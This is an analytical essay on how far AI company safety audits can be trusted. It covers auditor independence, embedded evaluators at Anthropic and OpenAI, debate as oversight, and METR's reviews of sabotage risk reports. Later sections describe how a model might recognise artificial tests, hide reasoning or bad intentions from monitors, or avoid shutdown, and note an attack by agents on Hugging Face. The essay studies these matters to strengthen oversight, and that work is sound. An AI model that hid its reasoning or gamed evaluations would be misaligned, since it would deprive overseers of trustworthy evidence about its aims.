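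Requiring experts to state their reasons could mean losing sound judgements that they can't yet explain. Neonatal nurses, for example, recognised infections before they could say what they had noticed. A hospital that ignored every warning without a stated reason would have missed some infections, and a nurse who knew the rule might have stopped giving warnings, or cited a temperature reading that had played no part in her judgement. An AI auditor who has read thousands of transcripts may similarly feel that something is wrong with a model before being able to describe it.

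Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's survey, although METR did not say so. The employees had observed that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Another researcher would understand these judgements and could question them. The statement that none of 16 people thought the model met a threshold is much easier for the public to follow, but it leaves out most of what the employees knew.

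Nguyen's objection does not support trusting every hunch. Kahneman felt sure of his assessments of army recruits even though they were worthless, and an auditor with no useful intuition could still claim that outsiders would not understand. The objection is also more convincing for warnings than for reassurances. An unexplained suspicion can justify a few more days of tests, but relying on an unexplained feeling that a model is safe would mean releasing it.

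### Reasons that come after the conclusion

An expert may also reach a conclusion by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards. Muehlhauser describes doing something close to this in a report on which animals are conscious. A table in the report compared species on four factors and listed the probability he gave each of being conscious. He explained that he started with intuitive probabilities, thought about what seemed to be influencing them, and filled in the table last. Without that explanation, a reader might have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the factors. The table was useful as a guess about his own thinking, but it was not independent support for his numbers.

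Most authors don't admit this, and may not realise it has happened. A company also has an incentive to keep improving its argument for releasing a model until it persuades people. The resulting report should reassure a reviewer less if the company could have written an equally persuasive one about a dangerous model. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance of danger at 10%, and the company could produce a convincing report for 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. After reading a convincing report, the reviewer should lower that estimate only to 9.5%.

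Suppose the second report makes specific claims, and an outside reviewer tests them. If such claims would survive testing for 95% of safe models but only 40% of dangerous ones, their survival lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 4.5%. The second report is worth more than the first, even if both are equally well written, because its claims would have been more likely to fail if the model were dangerous.

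Reviewers can look for signs that a stated reason did not influence the conclusion. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above 0.6, and the conclusion stayed the same. There is a reasonable explanation, because a score above 0.6 does not show that the model matches an entry-level researcher. But the test no longer supported the conclusion, so a reviewer had to ask what did. It is best to ask this before the results arrive, because an auditor who has written down which result would lead them to advise against release will find it harder to explain that result away.

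### Showing the reasons to people who can judge them

Nguyen's objection applies mainly to explanations for the general public. A company can avoid much of the problem by also giving its full reasoning to outside reviewers who know the subject well. An auditor can tell these reviewers that a model's answers "feel coached", show them the transcripts and discuss possible causes without first quantifying the suspicion.

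Anthropic has disclosed some of its reasoning to METR. It gave METR the full text of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, a draft of the internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team's review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier judgement that a model was below a danger threshold (METR, 2025). The exchange over the 2026 survey was closer to Goldman's debate than a published report can be. METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements in March and a draft of its review in April, and the final documents show which points Anthropic was expected to concede and which remained in dispute.

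The public then has to trust the reviewer instead, but this is usually a smaller problem because the reviewer can publish the checkable parts of what they saw. Few people could have judged Anthropic's argument from its summary, but after METR's review anyone could see that the lowest answer had been "below 50%". A reviewer can also tell readers how much the conclusions depend on material they cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents at four companies, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

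Qualified reviewers can still be misled by a persuasive argument, especially when they and the company's staff learned the subject from the same people. Including a reviewer from another field helps. A survey methodologist has no stake in disputes about AI, and would probably have asked to see the questionnaire before discussing what Opus 4.6 could do.

If an auditor cannot explain a suspicion even to another specialist, the company can test whether the auditor's suspicions are reliable. It can run a blind test in which the auditor records a hunch about each model before formally examining it, then compare the hunches with the planted flaws. An auditor who suspects flawed models much more often than sound ones deserves some deference on later hunches, at least about flaws of that kind, even without an explanation.

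## Interests and independence

Even a well-argued audit may lean towards the answer that suited the person who wrote it. Reviewers usually ask whether an auditor is independent, but that word can mean four things. An auditor is honest if she reports what she believes. She has a financial interest if she gains money when the company does well, for example because she owns its shares. She depends on the company if it can refuse her the next contract or the model access her work requires. She shares its outlook if she already thinks about AI much as its staff do.

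### How an honest expert goes wrong

Honesty does not protect an auditor from the other three. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, written after a run of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that professionals are often unaware of how far their interests have compromised them, through a process they call moral seduction. An accountant gives a client the benefit of the doubt on a small point, and the next doubtful point looks much like the first. Some years later the accountant is approving things that would shock a newcomer, without ever having decided to mislead anyone.

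An interest in the outcome can bias a person's judgment while they are still reading the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. An auditor who knows which verdict the company wants before she reads any transcripts is in the same position as the first group.

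Shares are the most obvious financial interest. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An employee with shares would also lose money if a model caused a scandal, so shares give them an incentive to be reassuring mainly about unlikely harms that would fall on other people.

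Relying on companies for work can bias auditors as a group even if it doesn't change any individual auditor's judgment. Suppose half the auditors are strict and raise a serious concern about 30% of models, while the other half are lenient and raise one about 10%. If all of them report honestly but companies never rehire an auditor who has raised a concern, then after five audits 17% of the strict auditors and 59% of the lenient ones will still have their clients. Nearly four in five of the auditors still working will be lenient.

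An auditor who learned the same theory of how models go wrong as the company's staff will tend to think of the same possibilities and run tests they have already run. A shared outlook can bias her in either direction. If she comes from a community that worries about AI, for example, she may be too ready to see danger in an ambiguous transcript, and paying her from a different source won't change that.

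In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero considers how people should rely on experts whose interests differ from their own. One sensible approach is to rely on such experts most where the interests coincide. A surgeon paid for each operation wants it to succeed as much as the patient does, so the patient can trust the surgeon's advice on how to do the operation more than the advice to have it. An AI company and the public both want to stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model, so a reviewer can place considerable trust in the advice of the company's security staff on how to prevent theft. Their interests differ on whether to release the model despite the remaining risk, because the company collects the revenue and other people bear much of the harm.

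### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives changes their reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe what happened when they changed this arrangement.

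They worked with the regulator for two years and drew lots to divide 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' readings.
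- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and most of the improvement came from the worst polluters.

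Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't require replacing them with more honest people. But the researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund or the engineers' visits. A company that adopted only the central fund might see a much smaller improvement.

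AI auditing lacks several features of the pollution audits in Gujarat. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the dust again, but the nearest equivalent for an AI model is an unannounced test on a copy with a planted flaw. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, while only a handful of organisations can examine a leading AI model. And the regulator in Gujarat could punish plants for what a truthful auditor reported, which gave them a reason to clean up. An evaluator who finds a danger at an AI company can usually report it only to the company and the public.

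### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026, AI companies began promising to let outsiders work in their offices. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that test AI, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which lists five conditions.

1. No AI company should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on its findings.
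2. Each company should embed several organisations with different kinds of expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and free to go straight to the company's board. The company may redact their reports only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
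4. The company should not retaliate against unflattering work, for example through lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a finding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton. Some of them run or work for evaluators, which would gain money and access from these conditions. That is a reason to examine the conditions on their merits, but several of the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

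The first condition is weaker than the Gujarat reform because it lets the company choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. A factory in Gujarat didn't need a contract that required a clean reading if it could hire a different auditor the next year. The fourth condition comes closer to addressing this problem, since an evaluator can hardly count on surviving a bad report if all its income comes from the company.

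### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

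Companies have sometimes had the power to block outside reviews of their work. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its review of the 2025 pilot report, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5.

A veto also weakens the favourable reviews that are published. Suppose reviewers reach a favourable verdict on 80% of well-run companies and 30% of badly run ones, and the public initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular company is badly run. One favourable review should lower that to 4%. If the company could have hired three independent reviewers and suppressed any bad verdicts, a single favourable review should lower it only to 6.9%. If people know that a single review took place and it never appears, they should raise the chance to 28%, but they can't do this for a review they have never heard of. A company that keeps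 a veto can limit the damage by announcing each review before it starts.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access much like an employee's. CNA describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and don't need approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. The third tier adds access like an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

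METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and the models' architecture is normally withheld too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question truly requires them. The six work apart from other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic, and those researchers cannot see their work. METR does not charge for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which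 they sell use of their models.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic allows it. Examiners can also quickly adopt the outlook of the bankers they work beside. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too readily to the banks, and one person told him that it had taken only three weeks on the job to see this set in. Working alongside a company's staff gives evaluators better information but also makes it harder to keep them independent.

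The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. In November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, based on an earlier project separate from the embedded team. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster too.

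His safety argument has some force, since a faster race would worsen the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic also profits from keeping rivals slow, so outsiders can't tell from a blacked-out passage which reason was decisive. A second outside organisation could read the full version and report only whether each deletion was necessary.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a subject. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and plans to test its monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models,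 is analysing training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish findings but that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests Goodfire's owners value their independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it.

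Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit its access. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, studying agreed claims about agreed models. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo, its researchers must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive.

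Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from them, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the deletions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI will not confirm what an employee said, and Apollo therefore cannot publish it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Newer evaluators at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
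| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | Anthropic pays Accenture | Unclear |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | More limited access | Employees on OpenAI's list |
| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Approval needed in the first tier | Redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |

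Both companies chose their own evaluators, as the factories did under the old system in Gujarat. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest of the three on all the other criteria, but most of its terms depend on Anthropic's continued consent.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better than those it gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, for a trial that summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under Apollo's terms, readers should at least be able to learn that something is missing from a report.

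### Did OpenAI break its promise?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the new terms fall well short of that. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

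The critics are right that the agreement falls short of the promised employee-like access, since Apollo's evaluators must clear unexpected conversations with management and cannot read internal messages. Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the task. To find out whether training rewarded deception, Apollo needs training data and copies of the model from different stages, which it will get. To find out whether staff privately distrust a safeguard, it needs to hear from people whom OpenAI would not have thought of, or would not have wanted, to put on the list. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equal to an employee's. In November, Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step.

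The rules about staff matter more because OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed their account and pointed to its continuing work with evaluators.

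Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who shows an evaluator an internal document may also be breaking a rule about documents. Outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who handled the same information the same way for another purpose. Even if OpenAI would have, other employees may decide that talking to evaluators is too risky, and Apollo will then hear less from them. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

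### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator came from the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced the partnership, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on 18 September, the day the open letter appeared. Accenture also helps its clients use AI, including Anthropic's models, for a fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Any doubts Faculty raised about Claude would therefore concern a product its parent company helps to sell. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's requirement that evaluators do no other significant business with the companies they examine.

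Anthropic says in its announcement that it is paying Accenture directly to evaluate its models because the work is important and urgent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic also says there that this arrangement is wrong for the long term, when the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models, and that Anthropic remains responsible for their safety. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, says evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

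Even if Accenture is too large to need any single client, individual evaluators at Faculty may still depend on the contract with Anthropic. Arthur Andersen did not need Enron, which paid it about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the accounting firm's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled Enron's account had built their careers around that client, and their judgement failed. A reviewer should therefore find out what the evaluators at Faculty would lose if Anthropic ended the contract, including whether their pay or promotion depends on it.

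Anthropic said in its October update that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty would have more trouble meeting this standard than METR would.

### Evaluators with the same friends and funders

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants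 would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the charge to most members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that people move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI, a university centre, a charity that funds AI safety and the Forecasting Research Institute before running the evaluation group Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a similarly connected charity funded the inspectors. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading every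 detail of the evaluators' conflicts.

He expects the reply that some of these donors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their views. He answers that his concern is the structure, including how it looks to the public. That makes his argument hard to refute with facts about individuals. It also means that a diagram of connections can't show how much those connections affect any particular verdict.

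METR's published work provides some evidence about its independence. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR reported that the company's progress had sped up to about twice the earlier rate. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have avoided both findings. The reports are much weaker evidence that METR's judgment is independent of the outlook shared in its circle, because people there already expected AI to speed up its own development. METR would give better evidence of this if it sometimes found a feared danger to be much smaller than its colleagues believed, and published the result just as prominently.

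Dependence on access has already affected METR's work in one respect. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR took no payment for it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They also disclosed that, while drafting and redacting, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants to investigate the next incident from the inside, but it is also the kind of pressure that Moore and colleagues describe.

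METR's finances make that pressure easier to resist. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With this money, METR could survive losing any one company's goodwill, though it could not then examine that company's unreleased models. Relying on donations also gives donors some influence and gives evaluators a financial interest in finding dangers, since their field may raise less money when it reports few.

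### When the best judge has a stake

Strict rules on independence can exclude the people who know most. A former Anthropic employee has inside knowledge, but may have friends on the team that ran the tests and may own shares whose value depends on the outcome.

It is possible to estimate how biased such a person would have to be to do worse than an ignorant but impartial auditor. In the earlier example, a tenth of the models were flawed, and a model cleared by an auditor who catches 20% of flaws still had an 8.6% chance of being flawed. Suppose that this auditor is the impartial outsider, and that a former employee could catch 60% of flaws with the same 5% rate of false alarms, but explains away a third of everything suspicious. The former employee's detection rate then falls to 40% and their false-alarm rate to 3.3%, so a model they clear has a 6.5% chance of being flawed. Their clean verdict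 remains better evidence than the outsider's until they dismiss about seven in ten of the problems they notice.

This calculation assumes that the former employee is equally likely to dismiss every kind of problem. But someone with shares may be most likely to dismiss the problems that would delay a release, and these may be the most dangerous ones.

A stake in the company can make a warning more convincing, though. Suppose the former employee is reluctant to report anything without strong evidence, and so flags 40% of the flawed models but only 1% of the sound ones. A model they flag has an 82% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 57% for one flagged by an auditor who catches 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. A reviewer should give extra weight to a warning from someone who loses money by giving it.

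Companies and funders can remove some conflicts of interest without losing insiders' knowledge. Before joining an audit, a former employee can sell their shares or let someone else decide whether to sell them. They can also avoid auditing their old team's work. Friendships and habits of thought are harder to give up, so it makes more sense to add people from other fields and let them publish a dissent. These outsiders can judge the findings themselves, with the former employee suggesting where to look.

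Companies would have to cooperate to change who selects and pays evaluators. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on AI, and a separate body could assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a sample of the work. There are too few qualified organisations for the body to always choose at random, but it could stop a company from dropping an evaluator after a bad report. California's governor signed a law in September that creates a framework for independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom proposed that a government license such organisations, warns that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence alone will not prevent this if companies still choose and pay their evaluators, since Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval.

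Evaluators who test only public models can avoid most of this dependence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan, a startup that ranks models by how they behave in its tests, says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to one kind of attack, even though it has developed safety tests with Nvidia. An outside evaluator like this can publish without any company's permission, but it cannot see training records or models that a company uses only internally. A reviewer who has reports from both embedded and outside evaluators can check whether the embedded evaluators' account of a model still holds once outsiders can test it.

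## Adversarial review

A reviewer with no conflict of interest may still not look hard for mistakes. In an adversarial review, someone is assigned to find what is wrong with a judgement, and the people who made it have to answer. A second opinion is different, because the second expert works on the question afresh and may never see the first one's reasoning. For example, two auditors can both pass a model without either testing the company's argument for releasing it.

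Peer review comes closer, since journals ask specialists to criticise a paper before publishing it. But they are deciding whether the paper deserves publication, and they usually spend a few hours on it and take the data on trust. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The average reviewer reported fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper, and a short training course made little difference.

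### Who answers whose objections

Goldman says an expert shows dialectical superiority when they keep answering the other expert's evidence and the other doesn't answer theirs. A layperson can't tell whether the replies are correct, but someone who knows more about a subject will more often have a reply, so the pattern is some evidence of who knows more.

Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. Suppose the better-informed of two experts wins 70% of exchanges. A layperson who had no idea which expert knew more should then put a 70% chance on the winner knowing more. If one side sends a speaker who wins 90% of the time when she knows more and 80% when she knows less, her victory raises the chance that she knows more only from 50% to 53%.

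Putting the exchange in writing partly solves this problem. Both sides have days to reply, so quick speaking matters little, and readers can see which objections nobody has answered. They still have to judge why an objection went unanswered. An expert may ignore one because it is silly, or because the other side has raised dozens and most of them don't matter.

### Does debate help a judge who knows less?

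Goldman's argument leaves open how often a layperson who listens to two experts ends up believing the right one. AI researchers have tested this because Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue against each other. Many of the experiments use questions about a long story that the debaters have read and the judge has not, so the judge is in roughly the position of an outside reviewer facing a company's staff.

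The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full passage were no more accurate with both arguments than with neither, although short extracts that people had picked for them did help. The judges still did no better when the team added a round of counter-arguments.

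Later experiments allowed longer debates and let the debaters quote the hidden text. Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A program checked each quotation against the text, so the judge could tell if a debater had invented one. Making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that skill in argument does less harm when both sides have it.

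Results since then are more mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human judges with weaker AI models. These judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate also improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but it gave no consistent benefit over answering alone on other tasks, such as mathematics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had human judges assess disputed claims, including some about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after talking to one, including people who initially doubted the mainstream view.

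In the story experiments, a debater could often point to a sentence that settled the question, but no sentence in a company's files settles whether its model has a hidden aim. In 2020, after running debates between people, Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Paul Christiano described what can go wrong in such cases. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater could not find. The honest debater could truthfully say that one step must be wrong, but somebody attacking a sound argument could say the same.

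The experiments also matched the two sides evenly and always had one side defend the truth. A company may have dozens of people who know its model well, while an outside review team may have two or three who first saw the evidence a month ago. If the reviewers run out of objections, the company may be right, or it may just have had more people working on the argument.

### When opponents try to find out why they disagree

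In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would settle it, rather than trying to win as debaters do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 22 people. The participants who were worried about AI were all specialists, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The others were mostly superforecasters, and their median estimate was 0.12%.

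The participants discussed the subject and searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, resolving even a crux this good would narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project.

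Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither misunderstandings nor different forecasts for the next few years explained much of the disagreement. The groups differed mainly in their long-run expectations and general outlook, for example in how much weight to give an argument about unprecedented events when most predictions of disaster fail. They were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for instance by causing extinction or a large fall in population. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%.

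If a company's strategist still disagrees with an outside critic after months of discussion, a reviewer should not assume either of them is stubborn or ill-informed. But if the strategist cannot name anything that would change their mind, the company's policy will probably not respond to evidence on that point.

### How Anthropic's risk reports changed under review

Arguments about particular models are easier to settle, because one side can often produce a fact the other lacked. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument rested mainly on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complicated things, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous aims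 that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of questions and revisions. METR read both the report and a draft of the review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, so it could see where insiders had doubts. An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report to address many of them, and METR's published review contained 3 significant objections and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

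METR objected mainly to the second claim. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a secret plan would have to work it out in words, which people could read. METR mostly accepted this for complicated plans. But recognising a test or not mentioning an unwelcome aim may be simple enough for a model to do without written reasoning, and training could have made it a habit. If so, transcripts that showed nothing suspicious were weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still thought this unlikely for such a limited model, and agreed that the risk was low.

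In another exchange, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for written reasoning that revealed bad intentions. Such penalties could teach a model to hide that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

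The people who gave the first answer may have been honest and competent. They had given a plausible answer that nobody had yet made them check. A reviewer should trust them somewhat more for correcting it to their own disadvantage, but trust their other unchecked answers somewhat less. METR had the same idea and asked to put its questions to employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

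The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker. METR received the report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft of its objections two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* records what became of each objection.

| METR's objection | What happened to it |
|---|---|
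| Anthropic treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous aims, though other stages of training might also produce them | METR dropped it after Anthropic revised the report |
| Anthropic had not stated clearly, in a form that someone could test, what abilities sabotage would take | METR dropped it after Anthropic revised the report |
| The report gave too little information on whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking | METR downgraded it from significant to minor after Anthropic privately described further checks |
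| The model refused to help with safety research less often than before, and Anthropic had not explained why | METR withdrew it after a private explanation |
| The model may recognise artificial tests, so passing them says little about hidden aims | It remained a significant objection |
| Anthropic had not measured how well the model could reason without revealing it, after training aimed at bringing this out | It remained a significant objection |

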